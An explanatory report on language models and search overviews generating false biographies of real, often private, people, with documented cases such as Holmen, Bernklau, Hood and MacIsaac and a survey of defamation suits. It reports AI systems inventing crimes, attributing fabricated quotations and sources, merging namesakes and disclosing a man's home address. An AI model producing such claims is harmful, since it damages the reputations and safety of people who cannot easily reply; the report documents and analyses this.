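# False biographies of private people written by language models, and the harm they cause

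## What counts as a false biography of a private person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use them to find out who somebody is, and usually get a short, fluent biography. Some of these biographies are partly or wholly untrue, and a few contain false claims that real people committed crimes such as bribery and embezzlement. Unlike celebrities, most people have no public record that contradicts the falsehood.

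### How a model writes about a named person

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators, describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older models behind ChatGPT. Each model uses a huge set of numbers, called weights, which represent how words and pieces of words (tokens) tend to occur together. OpenAI set these weights in two stages. During pre-training, the model processed trillions of words, over 99% of them from publicly accessible sources, and OpenAI adjusted its weights until it could predict the next token well. During fine-tuning, human trainers wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own answers, which pushed the weights towards replies that people find useful and away from harmful ones.

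Neither stage produces a directory of people. Suppose a user asks who Ilse Varnholt is (she is a bookkeeper at a village school, invented for this example). The software splits the question into tokens and runs them through the model's weights to produce the first token of the answer, which is often but not always the most likely one. It adds that token to the input and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It produces a birthplace, a job and a prison sentence in the same way. If thousands of articles mention a person, the likely continuation will often be true, but the model can still produce a smooth sentence about someone who is hardly mentioned anywhere, by following the general patterns of biographical writing.

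Models can nonetheless carry information about particular individuals. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) give the example of two famous German footballers, Thomas Müller and Gerd Müller. A model represents the surname differently depending on which first name comes before it. It is hard to judge from a model's prose how much information it carries about a person. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a small demonstration in which three popular models were asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. None produced the correct title or year, even though Kalai is a published researcher and his dissertation is a matter of record.

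Those steps describe a closed-book answer, which a model gives from its training alone. For a search-grounded answer, the software first runs a web search and passes text from the retrieved pages to the model, which writes its reply from that text and the question. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, work this way. ChatGPT can give either kind of answer. In tests by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, GPT-3.5 never supplied sources, while GPT-4 supplied links when it had searched. OpenAI has since added a newer search feature, which starts automatically when the model classifies a question as needing fresh or additional information, and which users can also switch on themselves. It does not run every time, so readers need to check whether an answer used search.

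Links help readers check a claim, but they don't guarantee that it is true. A retrieved page may be wrong or concern somebody else of the same name, and a model can misreport an accurate page. Binns and Edwards point to research that found fairly high rates of hallucination in commercial legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering. Search can also reduce privacy. When the Canadian testers asked both models the same questions, GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 without it. And if the web has no information about Ilse Varnholt, a search can't supply any true details about her.

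### How the stories go wrong

Researchers usually call this error hallucination, but they disagree about what the word covers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) defines it as a claim that the training data does not support, so even a correct guess counts. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines it as a claim that is false according to a stated reference for what is true. Both criteria matter here, because the falsehood harms the person described and the lack of support means that it came from the model rather than its sources. "Fabrication" therefore means a false statement that a model presents as fact without support in its training data or retrieved pages.

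A model that does not know the answer can say so or decline to answer instead of making one up. This is known as abstention. There is a statistical theory of why models so often guess instead.

A biography is still false if the model repeated a false rumour from a discussion forum instead of fabricating the claim itself. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thought this a real danger, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 partly on social media and forum posts. Outsiders will rarely be able to tell a repeated rumour from a fabrication, since OpenAI declined to let even the Canadian regulators examine its systems. It is therefore more practical to sort false biographies by how the text departs from the truth than by where the falsehood came from. Suppose that the invented Ilse Varnholt has two daughters, and that in 2019 she reported a colleague for stealing school funds.

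| How the story goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|
| It has no basis | "Ilse Varnholt is a former nurse who served four years for poisoning a patient." |
| It builds a falsehood around true details | "Ilse Varnholt, a school bookkeeper and mother of two girls, went to prison for insurance fraud." |
| It merges two people of the same name | "Ilse Varnholt, a school bookkeeper, lost her cycling licence for doping." (The cyclist is another Ilse Varnholt.) |
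| It reverses the person's role | "Ilse Varnholt stole school funds until a colleague reported her in 2019." |
| It credits a source that does not contain the claim | "According to the local newspaper, Varnholt resigned over missing money." (The newspaper printed nothing of the sort.) |

Real examples exist of each, and Binns and Edwards collect several. ChatGPT falsely described Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, as an embezzler. Text about Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert known as the "Aerospace Professor", attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist of the same name. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty parties in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. Binns, a professor at Oxford, found a clickbait website quoting him on whether an AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. He did not remember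 speaking to the site, which also placed him at Cambridge. He and Edwards suspect a language model wrote the quotation, but they have no proof.

The categories overlap, and they differ in how easily a reader can tell that the biography is false. Anyone who knows the person may recognise at once that a story with no basis is untrue. A falsehood mixed with true details is much harder to dismiss, because a neighbour who can confirm the village, the job and the two daughters has some reason to believe the rest. ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as the murderer of two of his sons, but it had his home town and his number of sons right. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada listed this mix of accurate and invented material, along with the authoritative tone of the answers, among the reasons users may trust the answers too much. In one of its tests, ChatGPT wrongly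 said that an academic was part of a research project, and confidently repeated the claim when the tester asked for confirmation.

When a biography merges people who share a name, every sentence may be true of one of them. These mergers are also hard for developers to untangle. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that when a person with a common name asks what its training data contains about them, the company often cannot tell whether a passage is about that person or a namesake.

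### Leaks and requested falsehoods

A model may also reveal something true that a person wanted kept private, such as a home address. Such leaks call for different protection. The leaked fact must be somewhere in the training data, the conversation or the retrieved pages, so a developer can reduce the risk by removing it, whereas a fabricated conviction has no source to remove. OpenAI reported that training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to withhold private or sensitive information was 98% and 100% effective respectively, but it did not corroborate these figures. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledged that training but still pointed to various wrong statements about private individuals in the models' output. One answer can do both kinds of harm if it gives a person's real address and falsely accuses them of a crime.

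In a false biography, the user wanted the truth, so falsehoods that a user requests are a separate matter. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of whether safety filters can apply written policies, includes a scenario in which someone wants a realistic press release about a politician's invented scandal, for comedy. That user knows the text is untrue. The danger is that it might circulate, and the person who asked for it would be at least partly responsible.

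*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open models, uses a similar definition in its tests for what it calls private person defamation. The threat is that a user looking for information about a real person receives something partly incorrect and prejudicial. One test looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about their life. Another used a two-stage prompt about a lawsuit that never took place, which is a useful borderline case because the user may believe the false premise in good faith. The models refused most of the requests for biographies, although results varied considerably by language and name. They rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in the one low-resource language tested (one with little digital text to train on), so a private person's protection may depend on the language of the request.

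### Who is a private individual

A private individual is a real person with no public role and little or no published record. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, described Holmen in similar terms in its complaint on his behalf, saying that he is not famous, has held no public office and has a job that keeps him out of the spotlight. Both parts of the definition are matters of degree. Some people appear nowhere on the web, but many more appear in a few places, such as a race result or an employer's staff page. Doctors and academics have directory entries and publications but are unknown to the general public; Binns and Edwards count Binns, who has a post at Oxford, among the "non-famous". A town councillor or a mayor like Hood has a public role and some press coverage, though seldom much outside the district.

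Models and search engines have less to go on when little has been written about a person, but a model can invent details without any data about them. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that personal information about private individuals is unlikely to appear in ChatGPT's answers because they occur so rarely in the training data. This is a reasonable argument about leaks of real information, but it doesn't apply to fabrication.

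The scarcity of information about private people also makes false stories about them harder for readers to check. A reader who doubts a story about a mayor's conviction can look through years of local reporting, but will probably find nothing about a school bookkeeper's. That doesn't refute the story, because many real convictions never reach the web. This matters most when the reader is an employer or a landlord. At the time of the Canadian investigation, OpenAI's policies barred automated high-stakes decisions without human review, but allowed people to use ChatGPT to support employment decisions.

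Private people also have less power to reply. Hood's complaint about ChatGPT made news around the world, but a private person has no press office and may never learn that a false story exists, because it appears in other people's chats.

The best-known cases mostly involve people at the more public end of this range, including a mayor, a radio host and several professors, and some patterns apply less well to people with less of a record. In a role reversal, the model gets a person's part in a real event backwards, but there is usually no account of such an event for someone absent from the web. The model is more likely to invent a story about that person or give them the past of a better-documented namesake.

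### Defamation and the accuracy principle

Defamation is a false statement of fact about a person, communicated to someone else, that harms the person's reputation; in written form it is libel. People who look up their own names and show nobody the answer therefore have no defamation claim on that basis, however vile the text. Binns and Edwards note that England has also required "serious harm" since the Defamation Act 2013, while American law generally requires some fault by the publisher, such as negligence. A claim may succeed even if no human wrote the text. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that existing defamation law can already deal with machine output.

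The accuracy principle in data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data correct, whether or not they show it to anyone. In the European Union, the principle is in Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It requires organisations to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate personal data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to rectification, and Article 18 lets people who contest the accuracy of their data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it. The European regulators' ChatGPT taskforce found that warning users that chatbots make mistakes is useful but not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024).

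A fabricated sentence about a very private person may not count as personal data at all, since the GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Binns and Edwards imagine a model that writes "Mia Müller has lied" when its training data contains no Mia Müller, because other Mias and other Müllers have appeared near talk of lying. They accept that this sentence may refer to nobody, even if real Mia Müllers exist, which would leave people with no online presence without the right to correction. That seems right when the user gives only a name. It is much less convincing when the user also types in a home town and an employer, because the question then identifies one woman, whatever the training data contained. The GDPR's definition looks fairly stable for now. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU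 governments agreed in October 2026 to keep it in their negotiating position on a package of changes to the GDPR. Talks between the EU institutions are still to come.

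## Documented cases and the harm reported

Nobody keeps a full register of false biographies. Most publicly known cases involve people who complained to a company, a regulator or a newspaper about what a model wrote about them. The subjects of the five best-documented cases without a court ruling range from a man with no public role to a prize-winning musician.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, is the only one of the five who is a fully private person. When he asked ChatGPT "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", it described a crime that never happened. It said that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and that he had been sentenced to 21 years for murdering them and trying to kill a third son. noyb's complaint states that nobody has ever accused him of a crime. The exchange took place in August 2024, according to *ChatGPT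 Allegedly Defamed Norwegian User by Inventing Child Homicide and Imprisonment*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI.

Some of the background was right. Holmen does have three sons, and noyb called the age gap between the boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* says the chatbot got the children's ages right, but noyb claimed only that the gap was similar. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had picked up data about the family or guessed correctly. Trondheim is a fairly likely guess for a Norwegian name because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but the three sons are harder to attribute to chance.

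Holmen contacted OpenAI and got a template reply. In March 2025, noyb complained to the Norwegian data protection authority that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. It still listed the case as pending 20 months later. By the time of the complaint, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that searches the web, and the story no longer appeared. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Holmen and noyb still worry that the false information remains in the model. The weights that produced the story might produce something like it again when ChatGPT answers without searching, even if they hold no stored copy of it.

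### Martin Bernklau

Bernklau falls somewhere between a private person and a public figure. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, describes him as a retired journalist. He covered trials in the German town of Tübingen for decades, so his name appears in many newspaper articles, but few people outside the region would recognise it.

In 2024 a court reporter typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it handled his articles. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot described him as a confessed child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and an undertaker who exploited grieving women. None of this was true, and the crimes were those of defendants whose trials he had reported. One answer gave his age as 54 and another as 37, which suggests that Copilot had attached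 his name to several men.

The answers also gave Bernklau's real address and telephone number, with directions to his home, so anyone who believed the accusations could find him. When Bernklau asked whether he really was a convicted father, Copilot said he was and added that it was regrettable that such a man had a family. He described the exchange in a German television report, which the video-translation company alugha published with a transcript.

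There are two explanations of the error. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer writing in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), presumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training data, where his byline appeared alongside words about abuse and fraud. Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, pointed out on the television programme that Copilot combines a language model with results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. If Korz is right, Copilot based its answer on accurate articles it had retrieved, but confused their author with the accused. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* notes that supplying the articles as sources would not have corrected that confusion, and that lawyers and judges may also be exposed to it. The same could happen to a private person who has appeared in print only as a witness.

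The authorities rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because they could not identify a human author. The accusations disappeared from Copilot's answers after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they came back three days later. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. Nieman Lab reported that by September 2024 the company had added a prepared reply saying that Bernklau is innocent. The reply also describes the false accusations, so users who ask about his case still learn of them.

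### Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley

Hood was the mayor of Hepburn Shire, a district northwest of Melbourne, and so a public figure, though mainly a local one. He learned from members of the public what ChatGPT was producing about him, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The false claim was that a court had convicted him of bribery and that he had spent 30 months in jail. In fact, he had been chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, when he discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. Hood told The Courier, a local newspaper, that whole paragraphs of the answer had accurate names, dates and places before the false statement that he had gone to prison.

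Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the errors (Prakash, 2023, *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery*). According to Hood, the company ignored the letter, then replied aggressively and relied on a small disclaimer on its website. But it corrected his role in the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when users asked about his past.

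Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Hood told The Courier that he gave up mainly because a trial would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. His lawyer described a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the content, according to *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024). In remarks quoted by Gizmodo Australia, Hood said that he had never started court action and that it was arguable how many people had read the text. These accounts are consistent if Hood only threatened to sue, which few private people could do, and OpenAI resolved the dispute by changing its product.

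Turley, a law professor at George Washington University and a regular media commentator, is a national public figure. Without mentioning Turley, Eugene Volokh, also a law professor, asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors had been a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with newspaper quotations. One of the five examples it produced was a false claim that Turley, whom it placed at Georgetown University, had been accused of harassing a student on a class trip to Alaska. The example included a quotation attributed to a March 2018 Washington Post article.

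In *Defamed by ChatGPT*, Turley (2023) replied that he had never taught at Georgetown, taken students on any trip or faced such an accusation. *ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts* (2023) reports that The Washington Post looked for the article attributed to it and did not find it. Volokh concluded that three of the five examples were probably false. His prompt may have contributed to the errors, because it asked for a fixed number of cases whether or not the model had enough real ones. Such prompts are less of a danger to private people, whose names are unlikely to come up unless the user types them in.

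OpenAI told the newspaper that it tries to be open about ChatGPT's possible inaccuracies and that it was making progress. 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when users asked about Turley, which suggests a block on his name.

### Ashley MacIsaac and other people named in AI Overviews

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, who has won several Juno Awards, the country's main music prizes. He was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, on 19 December 2025. Community members saw a false Google AI Overview about him and complained, according to Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), and the First Nation cancelled the concert.

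Google's AI overview falsely presented a musician as a convicted sex offender who had lured a child over the internet and was listed on the national sex offender registry. The Fader's *Musician says Google AI falsely accused him of sexual assault* (2026) explains that Google's system had confused him with another man, who shared only his surname. This makes the case more worrying for private people than a confusion of exact namesakes, because far more people share a surname with someone who has a criminal record than share a full name with one.

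Google changed the results. Its spokesperson said that when its features misinterpret web content, the company uses the examples to improve them, according to The Guardian's *Canadian Fiddler Sues Google*. MacIsaac complained that Google had neither contacted him nor apologised, and in February 2026 he sued it in Ontario for 1.5 million Canadian dollars. He ended the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court ruled on his claims.

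Ed Hope, a British doctor whose YouTube channel makes him a semi-public figure, made a similar complaint about Google's AI answers. He found a detailed story there that the medical regulator had suspended him for selling sick notes. Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reports that he said he had received no complaints or sanctions in his ten-year career.

The plaintiff in *Murray v. Alphabet* may be much more like Holmen. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* identifies him in its headline only as a "Utah man". He alleges that an AI Overview contained sex crime accusations against him that appear nowhere else on the web. If so, the system made up the accusations, whereas in MacIsaac's case it attributed someone else's real crimes to him.

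AI Overviews can show a false biography to people who ran an ordinary search and never chose to ask a chatbot. The false story about Holmen, by contrast, appeared in a chat that he had started himself.

### Which kinds of harm the cases document

| Person | Public or private | How he found out | Other readers before he complained | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holmen | No public role | Looked himself up | None known | Distress |
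| Bernklau | Many bylines, not widely known | Looked himself up | None known | Distress; disclosure of his address and phone number |
| Hood | Local mayor | Members of the public told him | An unknown number | Distress |
| Turley | National commentator | Volokh told him | Volokh, who checked the claim | Distress; repetition by a second chatbot |
| MacIsaac | Well-known musician | The First Nation showed him the text | Community members and concert organisers | Distress; a false belief; a lost concert |

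Distress appears in every row of the table because a false biography can distress its subject even if no one else reads it. Bernklau said the answers affected him severely and violated his dignity. Turley found the accusation comical at first, then menacing, since he already received death threats. MacIsaac told the news agency The Canadian Press, in a report carried by CKOM, that he had feared for his safety when he went on stage a few days after learning of the summary. These are the men's own descriptions, but there is little reason to doubt them.

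Evidence that a reader believed a false biography is much rarer. The best comes from the First Nation's apology to MacIsaac, which Stoddard (2026) quotes in *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*. The First Nation admitted that it had cancelled the concert because of "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". Such admissions are valuable because they come from the reader who was misled rather than the person complaining. Hood's constituents read the claim about him, but they may have told him about it because they doubted it.

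Holmen only fears that people will believe the story. He said that people think there is no smoke without fire, and noyb wrote that the answer could harm him if it leaked into his community. *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI* (Smith, 2025) quotes JD Harriman, an American lawyer, who noted that ChatGPT had not communicated the story to any third party and that Holmen would have to prove some harm, such as lost income or suffering.

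MacIsaac's concert is the only recorded loss of work among the five. Some businesses have reported similar harm. Wolf River Electric, an American solar company, says customers cancelled after reading false claims in Google's results. In July 2026 a Google AI Overview included the false claim that Anna Mae's Bakery in Ontario had closed, having confused it with a bakery of the same name in Illinois. The owner spent the following days correcting the mistake with callers and walk-in customers, PPC Land reported. Private people have no such chance to correct a mistake when an employer or landlord looks them up and moves on to the next applicant. Volokh worried in 2023 about searches before a job interview or a date. The First Nation's decision shows that the worry was reasonable, although it concerned a performer and not a job applicant.

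Within days, reporters at The Washington Post put Volokh's exact question to another system, Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. It repeated the accusation against Turley and cited, among its sources, the newspaper column in which he had denied it. The column had put his name and the accusation on the same web page, which the chatbot's search-grounded answer then used as evidence for the claim. Private people face less risk of this as long as nobody writes about them, but they face the same risk once they complain publicly. Holmen had almost no public record before 2025, and he now has an international one that consists largely of articles about a murder he did not commit.

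The accusations against Bernklau came back in a different way. Copilot made them originally and repeated them after the first fix stopped working. For someone with no press coverage, this kind of recurrence is more likely, because it doesn't depend on another system copying an article.

### What case reports cannot show

The cases prove that language models have produced grave falsehoods about real people, including at least one who was entirely private, but they don't show how often this happens. Calculating a rate would require the number of times people asked about somebody as well as the number of false answers, and only the companies could count the questions. Incident databases don't provide a rate either. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but these cover AI harms of every kind. More press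 coverage or a larger editorial team would also raise that number, even if models had not changed.

The way cases come to light also distorts the sample. Holmen and Bernklau found the false text by looking themselves up. Hood, Turley and MacIsaac heard about it from others, and all three have public roles that gave someone a reason to ask about them or to tell them. A private person has to look, and most who don't will never find out. The worst outcomes may be the least visible, since a rejected tenant might never hear that a chatbot was involved, whereas MacIsaac learned why he had lost the concert because the organisers confronted him with the text.

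Journalists and lawyers select the most shocking stories. The Washington Post mentioned a milder case in passing, in which a journalist contacted the researcher Kate Crawford about an article of hers that ChatGPT had invented. Few people would file a complaint over that, or over a wrong employer, so we can learn little about typical errors from the published cases. These cases may also make models appear to have more information about private people than they do. If a model generates family details at random for thousands of users, the details will match for a few of them, and those users will have the most disturbing stories to tell. ChatGPT's correct mention of Holmen's three sons could be such a match.

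Databases can add errors. The OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations*, an entry in a monitor that uses AI to label press articles, classifies the Holmen case as one in which ChatGPT directly caused reputational harm, although noyb had written only that the answer "could" harm him. The label on one article cites his legal action as evidence that the harm has already occurred. The same entry also lists articles about loneliness among ChatGPT users and about schoolchildren's homework. Counting such labels as cases of proven harm would give the wrong total.

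Outsiders can seldom repeat the original exchange. The Washington Post got only a refusal when it put Volokh's question to the free version of ChatGPT about a week later. The plaintiff in *Murray v. Alphabet* relies on screenshots. The best-known chatbot cases date from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since replaced the models they were running then, so even a perfect record of those years would not show how today's systems describe a person like Holmen.

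## Defamation suits and what courts have decided

Hood never carried out his threat to sue and MacIsaac withdrew his claim, but other people and businesses have taken AI companies to court over false output. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a June 2026 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, put the number of such claims in US courts at nine. The suits in this table match that count, and no judge has awarded damages in any of them.

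| Suit | Who is suing | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | National radio host | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft | Technology expert | In arbitration, by court order |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Political activist | Settled |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Solar company | Back in Minnesota state court since January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | The same activist | Google lost its motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
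| Keene v. Google | Author and former FBI operative | Part of the claim survived in September 2026; amended complaint in October |
| Murray v. Alphabet | Utah man, apparently private | Moved to federal court in May 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and Grybniak v. X | Businessman whom a regulator had charged with fraud | Filed by June 2026 |

Two of these suits are unlikely to guide later cases. Battle, whose biography Microsoft's Bing had combined with a convicted terrorist's, has to pursue his claim in arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a trial and whose results rarely become public. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he was at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Meta settled within months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI.

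Starbuck then sued Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) notes that the fabrications in the two suits are largely different, but the riot appears in both. Press coverage of the first suit may have helped bring the riot into Google's output, in the same way that a chatbot used Turley's column denying an accusation as evidence for the accusation.

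### What a US plaintiff must prove

The rules differ by state, but a plaintiff suing for defamation generally has to prove that a statement of fact was false, that someone read it, that it caused harm, and that the defendant was at fault. Lawyers call communicating the statement to a reader "publication", even if only one person sees it.

How much fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private individual normally has to show at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. Suppose a newspaper prints that Ilse Varnholt, the invented school bookkeeper, went to prison. If the reporter misread a court list and no editor checked it, the newspaper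 was probably negligent. If the reporter knew that the list named someone else, the newspaper acted with actual malice. Limited-purpose public figures count as public only on subjects where they have sought attention.

Both standards are awkward to apply to a language model because no employee reads its output before the user does. Courts therefore have to look for fault in how the company built the product or in how it responded to complaints.

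How far a case has got also matters. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they could add up to a valid claim. If the case survives, both sides must hand over evidence in discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, and the judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a jury to resolve. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's survey, concludes that early results favour AI developers, citing Walters, which OpenAI won at summary judgment. The rulings against Google in Delaware and Illinois came on motions to dismiss, so they don't contradict Walters. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss, which the Georgia court denied without explanation, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Starbuck's case has reached about the same stage as Walters's had before he lost.

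### Disclaimers and whether readers believe the text

AI companies' main defence is that nobody should take their products' output as fact. This defence succeeded in Walters, in unusual circumstances. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then supplied a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet connection and could not read it, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway, in which Mark Walters was the foundation's treasurer and was accused of embezzlement. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of anything. Riehl established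 within an hour and a half that the story was false.

Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the text as stating "actual facts" about Walters. ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the link and that its training data ended before the lawsuit. OpenAI's terms of use also told users to check output for accuracy. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what he called "flat-out fictional responses", and he admitted he had not believed this one. He also sat on the foundation's board, as *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog points out, so he was about as well placed as anyone to spot the mistake.

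Walters had argued that disclaimers should not have this effect. In a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" and then passes on the rumour. The comparison is a good one, since people who repeat a rumour don't escape liability by admitting they are unsure of it. Volokh likewise argues, in the title of a post listed under Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a communication can be defamatory even if readers realise there is a considerable risk of error. Goldman notes that if a general disclaimer were enough on its own, there would be no point in bringing any of these suits.

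Cason did not have to go that far, because Riehl had much more than a general disclaimer. He had a specific warning about the document he was asking about and a copy of the complaint to compare with the answer. A landlord who types an applicant's name into a chatbot has neither, so this part of the ruling is weak authority against someone like Holmen, although a company would certainly cite it. Experiments can test whether disclaimers change what ordinary users believe.

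Google has used the same defence for AI Overviews in a suit by James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*. Keene alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and that a later one added that he had murdered three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claims. The series is about Keene's efforts to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so the system may have confused him with the suspect, much as Copilot attributed to Bernklau the crimes of the defendants he wrote about.

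Google told the court in January that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given the disclaimers that come with them, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). Bot Mutiny, a news site that follows AI lawsuits, reports in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) that Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all.

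The Delaware court avoided the question in a similar way. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, declined to consider Google's disclaimers because Starbuck had not mentioned them in his complaint and Google had not shown which users saw which wording. The judge wanted to know how prominent the disclaimers were and whether people researching Starbuck had seen them, which Google will be able to address in discovery. Under the two decisions, a company can't end a case at the outset by pointing to a disclaimer when the court doesn't know who saw it, but neither judge has ruled that disclaimers are worthless.

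Adams also departed from Walters on a point that matters more to private people. Google argued that a plaintiff must show that the reader believed the statement. Adams replied that Delaware law has no such requirement, and that it is enough if a reader would understand the statement as defamatory. If other states take the same view, a claim would not fail just because the reader doubted the statement, as Riehl did.

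### Whether anyone else saw it

Publication is usually easy to prove in a libel case, because a newspaper has thousands of readers. A chatbot writes each answer for one user, and the next user may get a different one. Walters could at least name the person who read the answer about him. Starbuck had more trouble showing publication, and Adams's reasoning on this point is the most detailed so far.

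Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI systems produced between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include false claims that he had been accused of rape, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and had pleaded guilty after shooting someone in the leg. Google objected that he had not identified anyone who received any of the statements. Starbuck replied that his children and colleagues had seen them, that a woman had asked him whether the assault allegations were true, and that another person had told him they believed he took part in the Capitol riot. He also alleged that Google's own AI had "admitted" showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

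Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on the system's output for this one point while alleging that its other statements were habitually false. Adams accepted the allegation without finding it true, because Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, and the system could have tracked its users and reported the figure correctly.

That figure is poor evidence. A language model can invent a number of users just as it can invent a prison sentence, and nothing in Starbuck's account suggests that this one had access to Google's records. Yet Adams called the allegation "the necessary link" between the 22 statements and readers other than Starbuck. If discovery shows that the number was fabricated, Starbuck will need real people to testify. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that finding the two strangers would probably be a problem. Google may have logs that show whether other users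 received the statements, but a plaintiff can demand them only after surviving a motion to dismiss, and few courts make that as easy as Delaware's. Federal courts are stricter because they require a claim to be plausible, not just possible.

### Fault

Walters also lost on fault. Cason held that he could not prove even negligence, because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert witness said that the company led the industry in reducing mistaken output, and Walters did not call anyone to contradict this. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would make things up. Cason rejected this as strict liability, meaning liability for every error however careful the company had been, and reasoned that nobody could operate a large language model under that standard.

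Cason was right that negligence depends on care rather than results, but it is harder to decide whose care sets the standard. Goldman observes that OpenAI is so dominant that it more or less sets its own industry standard and will probably always meet it, while smaller companies may not. Clay Calvert, a legal scholar writing for the think tank AEI, is more positive, arguing that the ruling gives every AI company an incentive to make similar efforts. Both could be right, but comparing a company with the rest of its industry doesn't show that the industry is careful enough. A plaintiff with an expert might have argued that a reasonable developer would make its model decline to describe obscure people, or would block unsupported claims about crimes, but that argument was not tested in Walters.

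Cason classed Walters as at least a limited-purpose public figure, so Walters also had to prove actual malice. He had no evidence that anybody at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. Plaintiffs will lack such evidence for almost any fabrication the first time a model produces it.

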